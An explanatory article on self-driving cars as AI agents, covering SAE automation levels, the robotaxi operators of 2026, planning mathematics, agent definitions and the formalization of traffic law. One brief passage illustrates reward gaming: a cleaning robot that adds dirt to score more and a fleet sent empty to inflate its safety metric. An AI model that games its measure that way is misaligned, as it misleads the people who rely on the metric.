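# Self-driving cars as AI agents: following traffic rules and handling the unexpected

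## What does a self-driving car do, and where may it drive?

A self-driving car is a road vehicle in which a computer does all of the driving and no person watches over it. Its sensors, onboard computers, and the programs that turn sensor readings into steering and braking make up its automated driving system. In late 2026, most people who encounter a self-driving car encounter a robotaxi, which carries paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. There are thousands of robotaxis. Millions of private cars have a related system that steers and brakes by itself while the driver has to keep watching the road, and from the outside these cars are easy to confuse with self-driving ones.

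### The six levels

The standard vocabulary comes from SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers. Its *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels according to who performs the "dynamic driving task", which consists of steering, braking, accelerating and watching the road from moment to moment. Under the earlier *J3016* (2016), that task does not include deciding whether, when and where to travel, so a passenger who types in a destination is not driving.

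| Level | SAE's name | Who drives while the feature is on | Who acts when it cannot continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | The person | The person |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | The person, while the system either steers or controls speed | The person |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | The system steers and controls speed; the person supervises throughout | The person |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | The system | The person, on request |
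| 4 | High Driving Automation | The system, within set limits | The system |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | The system, wherever a person could drive | The system |

The most important distinction is between Level 2 and Level 3. Up to Level 2, a person must supervise at all times, however much the system is doing, but from Level 3 up, nobody has to supervise while the system is engaged. SAE marked this split in blue and green on its public chart, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *SAE International Clarifies Levels of Driving Automation in New Chart*. SAE calls Levels 1 and 2 "driver support systems" and Levels 3 to 5 "automated driving systems", as SAE International's *SAE Update* (2021) explains. People usually say "driver assistance" for a Level 2 car, although the standard uses that name for Level 1.

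A car's product name doesn't reliably show whether it needs a human driver. Tesla's Full Self-Driving, the feature that private owners use, is Level 2, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* (April 2026). The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), was then examining nine crashes. It had found that the feature failed to detect poor visibility and didn't alert drivers until just before impact. Level 2 drivers are supposed to be watching the road already, without waiting for an alert. Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi with no driver, steering wheel or pedals, runs on an "unsupervised" version of software also called Full Self-Driving, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026).

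At Level 3, the system does the whole driving task, but a person must stay ready to take over when the system requests it. Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives a snowstorm as an example of what might prompt a request. The person also decides whether and how to bring the car to a safe stop, according to Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*. The only Level 3 system Land Line identified as available to US consumers was Mercedes' Drive Pilot, which could be used only on certain roads in California and Nevada.

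The levels describe features, which a driver can switch on and off, so one car can operate at several levels during a trip. *Automated Driving*, a summary SAE issued in 2014, calls them "descriptive rather than normative and technical rather than legal". The level number indicates whose job it is to drive, but not how well that job is done.

### Limits, and what happens at the edge of them

Today's robotaxis are Level 4, which means they drive themselves, but only within certain limits. Engineers call these limits the operational design domain, which Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* describes as "when and where a feature is specifically designed to function". A domain can combine a map boundary with road types, a top speed, hours of the day and kinds of weather. Some of these conditions can change during a trip. Route planning can keep a car inside the map boundary, but fog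 can settle on a street the car is already using.

At Level 4 the system has to deal with that itself by bringing the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop in a suitable place. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the system does this when there is a malfunction or when the car is about to leave its domain. SAE calls this response the fallback and, in its 2016 wording, treats it as a separate skill from ordinary driving, since a system that can do one may be unable to do the other. Whether a place is suitable depends on the road. A car stopped at the curb of a quiet street poses little risk, but one stopped in the middle lane of a freeway is a hazard. If the system simply can't determine how to proceed, it may first request remote assistance, in which people elsewhere provide information or suggest a path while the system continues to drive.

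The design domain is the developer's own account of what the system can handle, but governments decide where the car may drive. A developer may have to keep its cars off freeways even if it considers freeway driving well within the system's abilities, as Waymo has had to in California since November 2026.

### One second at a crosswalk

An automated driving system repeats a cycle of sensing, prediction, planning and control many times a second. For example, a car might be traveling at 50 km/h (about 30 mph), 45 meters from a pedestrian crossing where a person is standing at the curb. At that speed, 13.9 meters per second, the car would reach the crossing in 3.2 seconds. A person walking at 1.4 meters per second covers about 4.5 meters in that time, which is enough to be in front of the car.

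The car first senses its surroundings. Cameras register color and shape, radar measures distance and speed, and lidar, a laser scanner, measures the distance to thousands of points around the car. Baidu's current robotaxi has more than 30 sensors and processes their data on board, according to a release by Uber, which offers rides in it. Software combines the readings into a list of objects, each with a position, a speed and a label. It also locates the car on a detailed map, which shows where the crossing is.

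The prediction system estimates what each object might do next. For the person at the curb, the two possibilities that matter are waiting and stepping out, and the system gives each a probability, say, 30 percent for stepping out.

The planner then picks a trajectory, meaning a path and the speed at each point along it. It typically generates many candidates and scores them for collision risk, traffic rules, comfort and progress. To stop from speed *v* at a steady deceleration *a*, a car needs a distance of *v*²/2*a*. With comfortable braking of 3 m/s², that comes to 32 meters, which at first leaves 13 meters to spare. If the car holds its speed for one second, 31 meters remain, which is too short for comfortable braking. If it slows at 1 m/s² during that second, it has nearly 32 meters left and needs only 28. Slowing slightly therefore keeps a gentle stop possible and adds almost no travel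 time, so a well-designed planner will do it while the person's intention is still unclear.

Control turns the chosen trajectory into brake pressure and steering angle, measures how the car responds, and corrects any difference. Then the cycle starts again with fresh data. Half a second in, the person puts a foot on the road. The next cycle detects the movement, the estimated probability of crossing jumps to near certainty, and the planner switches to a trajectory that stops the car before the crossing. The car yields through about ten small revisions to its plan, rather than through a single decision to "yield to the pedestrian" as a driving instructor would describe it.

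### Separate modules or one network

Engineers can build this cycle in two ways. In a modular system, each step is a separate program that passes a readable result to the next, first a list of objects, then a set of predicted paths, then a trajectory. Engineers write the rule for yielding at a crosswalk into the planner as a constraint or a penalty, which others can read, test and change. After a failure, engineers can tell from the logs whether the pedestrian was missing from the object list, or was on it and the planner braked too late.

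The handovers lose information, though. If the object list holds only a position, a speed and the word "pedestrian", the planner does not receive the fact that the person was looking at a phone. Mistakes in early stages also carry over into later ones, and hand-written rules for odd cases accumulate until they interfere with each other. The alternative is an end-to-end system, in which one large neural network maps sensor data straight to a trajectory. Developers train it largely on recordings of human driving. Training adjusts its weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, until its trajectories resemble the ones people drove.

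Such a network may stop for pedestrians at least as reliably as a modular system does, but no single part of it contains the crosswalk rule. It stops because the drivers in the recordings stopped, and the weights that produce the stop also serve every other maneuver. If those drivers also rolled through stop signs, the network will learn that too, unless the developer filters the recordings or corrects for it in training. Since there is no line of code to inspect, developers have to run the network through a great many scenes and count how often it follows the rule, and they still won't know how it behaves in scenes that nobody thought to try. For the same reason, a change in the law is harder to handle. A modular team can edit the planner and rerun its tests, while an end-to-end team has to change the training and then check that nothing else has shifted.

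In practice, modular and end-to-end systems differ less sharply. Modular systems also use learned networks for perception and often for prediction, and even a perfectly written rule doesn't help if the perception network misses a pedestrian. An end-to-end network can have extra outputs, such as the objects it has detected, and a developer can add a separate checker that rejects any trajectory that breaks a stated rule. The rule is then again in an identifiable part of the system. However, the checker needs its own reliable picture of the street and a rule precise enough to compute.

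### Who runs driverless services in late 2026

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, is by far the largest operator in the United States. *Teslas Cybercab had a rocky first month in Austin* (Formosa Deportiva, 2026), a copy of a CNBC article from early October, reports that Waymo has over 4,000 driverless vehicles, provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week and has driven 270 million miles in total. Bloomberg estimates cited in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) put more than 1,200 of the cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix, but only dozens in Denver. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites state data showing 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in California in September, or about 357,000 a week, which would be about two-thirds of the company's rides. Nearly half of the California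 miles were driven without a passenger.

Waymo's public service now keeps to surface streets. It drives in 15 metropolitan areas and had offered freeway rides in five of them (the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin), according to Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. After the California DMV barred it from freeways, Waymo paused these rides in all five areas. It had launched them only in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*.

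The size of Tesla's service is harder to determine. On November 25 the Texas register of automated vehicles listed 1,556 Tesla robotaxis, according to Tesla Mag's *822 Cybercab contre 734 Model Y*. Waymo had 1,321 there a week earlier. But a registered car is not necessarily carrying riders, as Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) points out, and other measures suggest a much smaller service, at least until recently. Engadget's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026) reports that in August a volunteer tracker logged 170 Tesla rides in Austin over two weeks, all unsupervised, in 54 different cars. In early September Tesla announced its first million unsupervised miles; by then Waymo had passed 200 million, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*. The Cybercab has carried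 the public in Austin since September and in Dallas since November 19, alongside ordinary Model Y cars.

Amazon's Zoox had about 100 vehicles in March, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zoox robotaxis to roam in more San Francisco neighborhoods* (2026). It operates on city streets in parts of San Francisco and Las Vegas. Its cars have no steering wheel or pedals, so it needed an exemption from federal vehicle standards before it could charge for rides. NHTSA granted one in July for up to 2,500 vehicles a year over two years. Zoox began charging in Las Vegas in August, while San Francisco rides stayed free, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zoox to begin paid rides following first-of-its-kind regulatory approval* (2026). By mid-November it had carried nearly a million passengers, according to Focal News' *Zoox Expands Robotaxi Service to Downtown Las Vegas and Arts District* (2026).

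The main Chinese operators are comparable in size to Waymo, though their figures need to be read carefully. In its third-quarter results, Baidu (2026), the search company that runs Apollo Go, reported a presence in 30 cities and more than 390 million autonomous kilometers by the end of October. That is close to Waymo's 270 million miles (435 million kilometers), but Baidu's total includes driving that was not fully driverless. In a July release, Baidu (2026) put the fully driverless share at about two-thirds and reported 3.2 million fully driverless rides for the first quarter, or roughly 250,000 a week. Its rival Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September, according to wallstreetONLINE's *75 % mehr Umsatz*. *Pony AI Aktie* (2026) lists paid driverless service in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen.

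Growth in China stalled for part of the year. According to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026), the authorities suspended new permits in April, after more than 100 Baidu robotaxis failed at once in Wuhan, and had begun issuing them again by late July. A third Chinese company, WeRide, runs its best-known service in Abu Dhabi. WeRide (2026) announced in February that its routes there include highways to and from the airport, though the downtown districts it added that month opened with a specialist still on board.

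## Why is a self-driving car classed as an AI agent?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that perceives its environment and acts on it in pursuit of goals. The self-driving taxi was a standard example long before anyone could ride in one. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of the field's leading textbook, Russell and Norvig (1995) defined an agent as anything we can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through "effectors". They spent much of the chapter designing an automated taxi driver, which they admitted was "somewhat beyond the capabilities of existing technology". They chose driving partly because it is familiar and partly because a driver can always face a combination of circumstances that nobody has met before.

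### The automated taxi

A designer starts by writing down what the agent should achieve and what it has to work with. Weld and Fox, in *Agents & Environments*, a set of university lecture slides, fill in four entries for the same taxi:

| Entry | Automated taxi |
|---|---|
| Performance measure | Safe, fast, legal, comfortable trip; as much profit as possible |
| Environment | The road network, the vehicles and people on it, and the taxi's passengers |
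| Actuators | Steering, brake and accelerator, plus the horn and turn signals |
| Sensors | Cameras and sonar for the surroundings; GPS, odometer and speedometer for the car's own movement; sensors in the engine; a keyboard for the passenger |

This description would fit a 2026 robotaxi if radar and lidar replaced the sonar and a phone app replaced the keyboard.

People, rather than the agent, set the performance measure, and they can get it wrong. Russell and Norvig warn that a cleaning robot scored by how much dirt it picks up will add dirt to the floor so it can pick up more. Similarly, a robotaxi company that judged its cars only by crashes per mile could improve their score by sending them empty around quiet suburbs at night.

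Even a sensible performance measure can contain conflicting goals. Suppose a delivery van blocks the lane on a street with a solid center line. Driving around it is faster than waiting but may be illegal. If a ball rolls into the road, braking hard protects a child who may be running after it, but it throws the passenger forward and may surprise the driver behind. Russell and Norvig say only that there will be trade-offs. Their longer list of desirable qualities includes "minimizing violations of traffic laws", which treats legality as a matter of degree. The measure "safe, fast, legal, comfortable" doesn't rank its goals, though engineers have since worked out ways to rank the rules.

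In the chapter, the difficulty of designing the taxi also depends on whether it will use freeways, whether it will work in Southern California or Alaska, and whether it must ever drive on the left. A more restricted environment makes the design problem easier. Today's operators restrict the environment by defining an operational design domain, which specifies where and under what conditions the car is meant to drive.

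### What kind of environment is a street?

Russell and Norvig classify environments by five properties, and taxi driving is the difficult case for all five. Chess without a clock has only one of these difficulties, which is that each move affects later moves.

A street is only partly observable. A parked van hides whoever is behind it, and a driver who isn't looking in the mirror cannot tell an empty lane from an occupied one. The software therefore needs a memory and some way to represent what it doesn't know. It is also uncertain, since a pedestrian in full view may wait or walk. Engineers often model both difficulties with a partially observable Markov decision process, which Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, treats as the key to understanding how these cars work. The software holds a belief *b*(*s*), a probability for each possible state *s* of the street. After an action *a* and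 a new observation *o*, it updates the belief:

*b*′(*s*′) ∝ P(*o* | *s*′, *a*) × Σₛ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*)

The sum predicts how the street will have changed, and the factor in front of it corrects the prediction by how well each state explains the sensor readings. For example, the software might estimate a 20 percent chance that a cyclist is riding behind a bus. Then a gap opens through which the sensors would detect a cyclist nine times out of ten, but they detect nobody. The chance falls to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.80), or about 2 percent. A careful planner will still leave some room because a cyclist could be there.

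The street is also sequential. Being in the wrong lane now can mean missing a turn later, so the planner must look ahead. It is dynamic, meaning it changes while the planner is working, so planning time is limited. At 50 km/h, a car covers 7 meters in half a second, and a slightly better plan may not be worth that delay. Finally, the street is continuous. There are infinitely many ways to turn a wheel, so the planner can't list every option as a chess program can list every legal move, and has to sample trajectories instead.

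An oil refinery also has all five of these properties in the textbook's classification. The street differs from it because other agents share the street, a property that later editions added. A driver who sees a robotaxi edging into a lane may slow down to let it in or speed up to close the gap, so the planner has to predict how people will respond to the car's own movements. If it treats people only as moving obstacles, the car may wait a very long time at a busy merge.

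An agent can be rational without being right every time. Russell and Norvig imagine a man who crosses an empty street to greet a friend and is killed by a cargo door that has fallen off an airliner. His choice was still rational, given what he could have known. Crossing without looking would not have been rational, because looking is itself an action he could have taken first. Similarly, a self-driving car that creeps forward at a blind junction is acting to get information, and a good designer will count that as useful.

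### Reflex, goal, utility and learning

The crudest program for driving would be a table that gives the right action for every possible history of camera images. Russell and Norvig estimate that an hour of video from one camera would need a table with 2 to the power of 180 billion entries. A reflex agent replaces the table with rules such as "if the car in front is braking, brake". This works only when the current image contains all the relevant information. On some older cars, a single image doesn't show whether the red lights are brake lights or tail lights, so the program has to remember at least the previous frame.

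A goal-based agent also predicts the results of its actions, which it needs to do because the traffic at a junction doesn't determine whether a taxi should turn left. This design also adapts better than a reflex agent. When it starts to rain, the program can revise one estimate, the brakes' maximum deceleration. If that drops from 7 to 4 m/s², the shortest stop from 50 km/h grows from 14 to 24 meters, and following distances and speeds in bends change accordingly. In a reflex agent, somebody would have to rewrite each rule.

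A goal only separates success from failure, though, so it can't rank the many trips that reach the destination. A utility-based agent gives each outcome a number, its utility, and picks the action with the highest expected utility. The planner in the crosswalk example is utility-based because it scores each trajectory by several criteria.

Someone has to choose the weights. Suppose parked vans hide 60 meters of sidewalk, passing them at 30 km/h takes 3 seconds longer than at 50, and slowing down prevents one collision in ten million passes. Slowing down is then worthwhile only if the designer counts a collision as worse than 30 million seconds of delay, which is almost a year. With a lower figure, the car passes at 50 km/h, and with an infinite one it never drives at all, because every trip carries some risk. Roff argues that the trolley problem, the puzzle about whom to hit when a crash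 is unavoidable, has distracted people from design choices like this one, which matter more morally. That seems right, if only because the planner applies its weights on every street and true trolley dilemmas are rare.

According to Weld and Fox, a learning agent also has a critic that compares results with a standard, a learning element that changes the program, and a problem generator that suggests new things to try. In a robotaxi service, these parts are mostly at the developer's offices, where engineers review incidents, generate simulated scenes and retrain the networks. The car receives the result as a software update. The term "learning agent" therefore fits the fleet and its developer better than it fits one car, which may drive the same way the day after a near miss.

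Real vehicles combine several of these designs. In *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle*, Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues (2017) describe fast reactive components working alongside a deliberating agent that holds the goals and makes the high-level decisions, so engineers can examine those decisions separately. They programmed such an agent for a simulated taxi and used a model checker, a tool that goes through every possible execution of a program, to prove that when a crash was unavoidable, the taxi always chose the obstacle that would damage it least. But this taxi moved in four directions on a grid of fixed obstacles, so the proof covers the decision and leaves out nearly everything that makes driving on a street difficult.

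End-to-end networks are harder to classify. Such a network is built rather like a reflex agent with a memory, and it may have no explicit utility function. It is still an agent by the textbook's standards, because an agent can score well on a performance measure without representing that measure internally.

### The car beside AlphaGo and a language model

When people in technology say "agent" today, they usually mean a language model that uses software tools. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compared seven definitions from computer science and drew four dimensions from them, each with grades from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with how consequential that environment is. Goal complexity concerns how many subgoals the system must handle,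 and generality the range of tasks it can do. They graded four systems:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go | A.3 | E.1 | GC.2 | G.1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | A.2 | E.2 | GC.3 | G.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 |
| Waymo car | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.2 |

The Waymo car is rated A.4 because it can do the whole job alone in certain circumstances, while people keep some oversight in others. AlphaGo chooses its own moves, but people start and end its games and deal with technical faults. Claude can carry out long sequences of actions but, as an A.3 system, still depends on a person for critical decisions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted this scale from the SAE levels, but the two do not match exactly. A Level 4 car must bring itself to a safe stop when it reaches its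 limits, whereas A.4 has people step in at that point. The car may also request human help in unusual cases, which is a little like A.3.

The efficacy rating combines the size of a system's impact with the type of environment it acts in, which can be simulated, mediated by people, or physical. The Waymo car is rated E.4, which corresponds to an intermediate impact in the physical world, where a collision can't be undone. AlphaGo plays superbly but affects only a game. Claude mostly influences the world through the people who read its output, although it can also operate a computer directly.

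The car's goal complexity is high because, like the 1995 taxi, it has to plan a route, avoid obstacles and obey traffic rules while balancing safety, speed and comfort. Claude is also rated high because it coordinates several objectives over a long task. AlphaGo is rated lower because its only aim is to win, however long the sequence of moves. The car is less general than both language models because it can handle only the closely related tasks that make up driving.

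These grades are informed judgments, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say the field still needs ways to measure the dimensions. They also stress that a profile changes when developers add tools or deploy a system differently, so the row for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, is probably the most outdated. The grades are coarse enough that all four would presumably stay the same after Waymo stopped its freeway rides in November 2026, even though its cars gave up their fastest driving.

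### Is the label too generous?

Under the textbook definition, a thermostat is an agent because it senses the temperature and switches the heating on. Russell and Norvig accept such consequences. They call a clock a "degenerate agent" because nothing it perceives affects what it does, and they treat a calculator's square-root function as a very simple agent. They describe the concept as "a tool for analyzing systems", not a way to divide the world into agents and everything else. On that view, the label is worth using where it helps to explain behavior. A wiring diagram is enough to explain a thermostat, but it would be very hard to explain why a robotaxi slowed down beside a parked van without mentioning the robotaxi's goals and its estimate of what might be behind the van.

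Grades help here, though not on every dimension. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales, a thermostat would probably get A.1 for autonomy, GC.1 for goal complexity and G.1 for generality. Its efficacy would be E.3, the same as Claude's, because a thermostat acts directly on the physical world. They offer the efficacy grid only as initial guidance, and this result suggests reading the four grades together.

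A self-driving car can be an agent even though its passenger chooses the destination. Wooldridge's 1999 definition requires only that a system act autonomously to meet its design objectives. One of the seven definitions, from Franklin and Graesser in 1997, requires an agent to pursue "its own agenda", and a robotaxi pursues its passenger's. But human taxi drivers don't choose the destination either, and in law an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another person, the principal. The car also sets many smaller goals of its own, such as which gap to merge into and where to pull over, though it would score higher on goal complexity if it picked its own destinations.

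The car's reliance on remote assistance is a weaker objection, since autonomy comes in degrees. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy desirable only if a system is contained, aligned with human aims and limited in what it can do. Russell and Norvig's stricter definition raises a more interesting problem. They call a system autonomous to the extent that its own experience, rather than knowledge its designer built in, determines its behavior. By this standard, a car can drive with nobody in the driver's seat and still have little autonomy. They describe a dung beetle that loses its ball of dung on the way home and goes through the motions of plugging the nest anyway. A car that follows a stored map after a road crew has moved the lanes makes the same mistake.

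Some newer definitions of "AI agent" would exclude the car. Lassiter and Bent (2026) found in *Defining AI Agents* that the term still has no standard meaning, and they quote conflicting definitions from two companies. OpenAI's definition, systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", fits a robotaxi well. Anthropic's covers systems in which language models direct their own processes and use of tools, so it would include a self-driving car only if a language model were in charge of the driving. OpenAI's broader definition is more useful for studying cars because it doesn't depend on what kind of program does the driving.

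### What writers on software agents borrow from cars

Research on AI agents has borrowed most visibly from self-driving cars in its use of numbered scales. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) cites the SAE levels as evidence that graded scales can anchor regulation and industry practice where safety is critical. It also traces such scales back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for operating undersea vehicles remotely. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) applies a similar six-level scale to artificial agents in general. At its Level 3, an agent works alone in some conditions and decides when to hand control back to a person.

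*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines five levels by the user's role, from an operator who directs every action to an observer who can only monitor. It treats autonomy as a design decision, so a developer can give a very capable agent little freedom. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its title. This distinction is useful for self-driving cars. For example, California's freeway ban changed what Waymo's cars were allowed to do without changing their software.

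SAE level numbers do not transfer neatly from cars to other AI agents. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) sets the SAE levels beside several other scales in one table. For a car, Level 5 means an unlimited environment, but in the column that grades AI systems by task length, it means work lasting weeks or months. Most robotaxi rides take less than an hour, which is around Level 3 in that column. "Level 4" is informative for a car because the standard specifies whose job it is to drive and requires stated limits. Giving a level number to a software agent with a web browser does not set comparable limits, which such agents usually lack.

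Lawyers have taken up the idea of a machine that obeys the law. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose that in high-stakes settings, above all in government, developers should be required to design AI agents that refuse to break the law, even on their principals' orders. They contrast these with "AI henchmen", which break the law for a principal whenever they are likely to get away with it. The proposal would place legal duties on the agents themselves without giving them rights. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines whether existing law offers a model for such an actor and whether the engineering is feasible.

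Earlier scholars had already discussed a law-following car, usually imagining that engineers would translate a few rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this picture is outdated because language models can read statutes, follow changes in the law and consult lawyers in hard cases. Their definition of an agent covers only work done on a computer, which excludes robotics. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, use a wider description that includes action in real-world environments. They also doubt that agents should obey every law perfectly, and they point out that people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, such as traffic laws. Designers of self-driving cars already have to decide how strictly the car should obey the law when it is behind the delivery van. In the 1995 account, obeying the law is one aim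 to balance against others, while in the law-following account it is a limit on all the car's aims.

The likeness is weak in other respects. The henchman problem hardly arises between a robotaxi and its passenger, who can enter a destination but can't order the car to speed. If the car breaks the law, the more likely cause is a developer's choice or something a network learned from human drivers. A software agent can often pause safely until somebody approves its next step, but a car that freezes in a traffic lane creates a new danger.

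Governance scholars sometimes deliberately separate self-driving cars from AI agents. In *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, Raji and Bashir (2026) identified about 995 papers on AI governance, then excluded 552 on autonomous vehicles, military equipment, drones and similar devices, reasoning that governing these differs from governing software. That is reasonable for a review of software agents, but it leaves out the agents with the longest record on public roads.

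When it comes to obeying the law, the largest difference between a self-driving car and a language model is time. A language model can read a statute before it acts, and it often does no harm if this takes several minutes. In the crosswalk example, the car would have reached the crossing in 3.2 seconds, so before the trip begins, its engineers have to put the law into a form the planner can use.

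## Can traffic law be written so that a machine can check it?

Parts of traffic law can be written so that a machine can check them. For example, a program can check whether a car is obeying the speed limit by comparing two numbers. Most of a traffic code is harder to put in that form, because legislators wrote it for people who know what a street is, can see what is happening on it, and will use their judgment where the text doesn't cover a situation.

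### Why a traffic code is not yet a specification

*SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) works with a typical provision from the German road traffic regulations (StVO), which requires that a driver generally keep a distance "large enough" to stop safely even if the car ahead brakes suddenly. A program can't check a gap in meters against "large enough" until someone decides how hard the car ahead might brake, how hard the following car can brake, and how quickly the following car reacts. The word "generally" also allows exceptions without listing them.

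Drafters use open-ended terms on purpose. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) points out that terms such as "reasonable distance" and "due care" let the same rule fit very different circumstances. A self-driving car's planner has to work out what is reasonable before it brakes, whereas a court can do so afterwards.

Many of the details are in court decisions rather than in the statute. Zin and colleagues use twenty rules that German courts have set for one road marking, the solid white line. A driver must not cross it to overtake, to turn left into a driveway, or to get around a car that is waiting to turn left. A driver may cross it where it marks the edge of the road. Properly stored cargo may stick out over the line if it would otherwise endanger traffic on the right, as long as it doesn't endanger oncoming traffic. The vaguest of the twenty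 rules allows crossing only in "exceptional cases", and a robotaxi stuck behind a delivery van would need that rule.

The law also varies by place and date. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, note that speed limits differ between cities in one country, and that amendments take effect on set days, so the software must switch to the new rule promptly. Several provisions can also apply at once. For example, whether a left turn is legal may depend on the signal, the road markings and who has the right of way.

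Finally, a driver has to perceive the road to apply any traffic rule. To obey "stop at a red light" at a junction with five lights, the driver has to know which one controls their lane. People rarely need to be told, but a formal rule has to take that fact as an input.

### From a red light to a formula

In 2020, Maierhofer and colleagues formalized German highway rules in four steps. They extracted a rule from the legal text, made it concrete, defined the basic statements it needs (called predicates), and combined these into a formula. Zin and colleagues still treat this method as a model for such work, and it also works for a rule about red lights.

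The extracted rule is that a driver facing a red light must stop before the stop line. In concrete terms, the car's front bumper must not pass the line while the light for its lane is red. A car that had already passed the line when the light turned red has not broken the rule. Two predicates are enough to express this. "Red" is true when the light for the car's lane is red, and "behind" is true when *d*, the distance from the front bumper to the line, is greater than zero.

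The formula is written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold always, eventually or until something else happens. Tulcan, Bohrer and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications*, take "next" and "until" as basic and build "always" and "eventually" from "until". In the usual notation, the operators are:

| Symbol | Name | When it is true |
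|---|---|---|
| ¬φ | Not | φ is false |
| φ ∧ ψ | And | φ and ψ are both true |
| φ → ψ | If, then | φ is false, or ψ is true |
| X φ | Next | φ is true one time step later |
| G φ | Always | φ is true now and at every later step |
| F φ | Eventually | φ is true now or at some later step |
| φ U ψ | Until | ψ is true now or later, and φ is true at every step before that |
| φ W ψ | Weak until | φ U ψ is true, or φ stays true to the end |

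With these, the rule is:

G( (red ∧ behind) → (behind W ¬red) )

Whenever the light is red and the car is behind the line, the car stays behind the line until the light is no longer red.

The choice of temporal operator affects which cars break the rule. With the ordinary "until", a car waiting at the light would break it if the recording ended before the light changed, because "until" requires the change to happen. "Eventually" would be worse. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) illustrates temporal logic with the rule that at a red light the car must eventually stop before the intersection. Translated literally, that rule allows a car to stop and then drive through the red. A car that slows down early and reaches the line on green without stopping would also break it.

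Exceptions need further predicates. Most US states allow a right turn on red after a full stop, so an American version would replace "¬red" with "¬red or may turn right". The predicate "may turn right" would have to require that the car has stopped, that no sign forbids the turn, and that the car yields to people crossing. Rules with deadlines need metric temporal logic, which attaches a time window to an operator, such as "eventually, within three seconds". Tulcan and colleagues add operators for space, so that a formula can refer to the cell in front of a car or to its left.

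A formula like this gives only a yes or no. Engineers often want to know by how much a trajectory keeps or breaks a rule, and they measure this with a number called robustness, which is positive when the trajectory satisfies the rule and negative when it violates it. For the statement *d* > 0, the robustness is *d* itself. "Not" flips the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the lowest value over time, and "eventually" takes the highest.

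Suppose a car is traveling at 10 m/s and is 22 meters from the line when the light turns red and stays red. The robustness of the formula is then the smallest value that *d* reaches. If the car brakes immediately at 2.5 m/s², it stops after 10²/(2 × 2.5) = 20 meters, 2 meters short of the line, so the robustness is +2. If it brakes just as hard but half a second later, it travels 5 meters before braking and stops after 25, with its bumper 3 meters past the line, so the robustness is −3. A planner can use these values to determine which trajectory is legal and how much earlier the car would have to stop on the illegal one.

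Robustness can misrepresent how serious a violation is, though. A car that drives straight through the junction loses another point of robustness for every meter it travels while the light is red, although it has committed only one offense. Robustness is also measured in each rule's own units, so being 3 meters past a stop line and driving 3 m/s over the speed limit get the same number even though they aren't equally bad.

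"Always" is also not quite the same as "must". Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, explain that in ordinary temporal logic, whatever is always true is true now, whereas people and cars sometimes fail to do what they ought to do. If a program treats "the car always stops at red" as a fact about the car, a single violation creates a contradiction, from which any conclusion follows. This does little harm when a program only checks a trajectory and reports the violation, but it matters more when a car has already rolled over the line and has to decide whether to stay there or clear the junction. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use deontic logic, which deals with obligation and permission and in which an agent can have a duty and fail to fulfil it.

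### How much of the law is in this form?

Albert Rizaldi and Matthias Althoff began publishing formal traffic rules in 2015. With colleagues, Rizaldi encoded parts of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, the treaty behind many national codes, in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They also used it to verify a checker for the safe-distance rule. In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020), Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll used temporal logic to express highway rules such as keeping a safe distance and passing only on the left. The same year, Maierhofer and colleagues, including Althoff, formalized rules for safe distance and overtaking on German highways. They added right of way and traffic lights at intersections in 2022.

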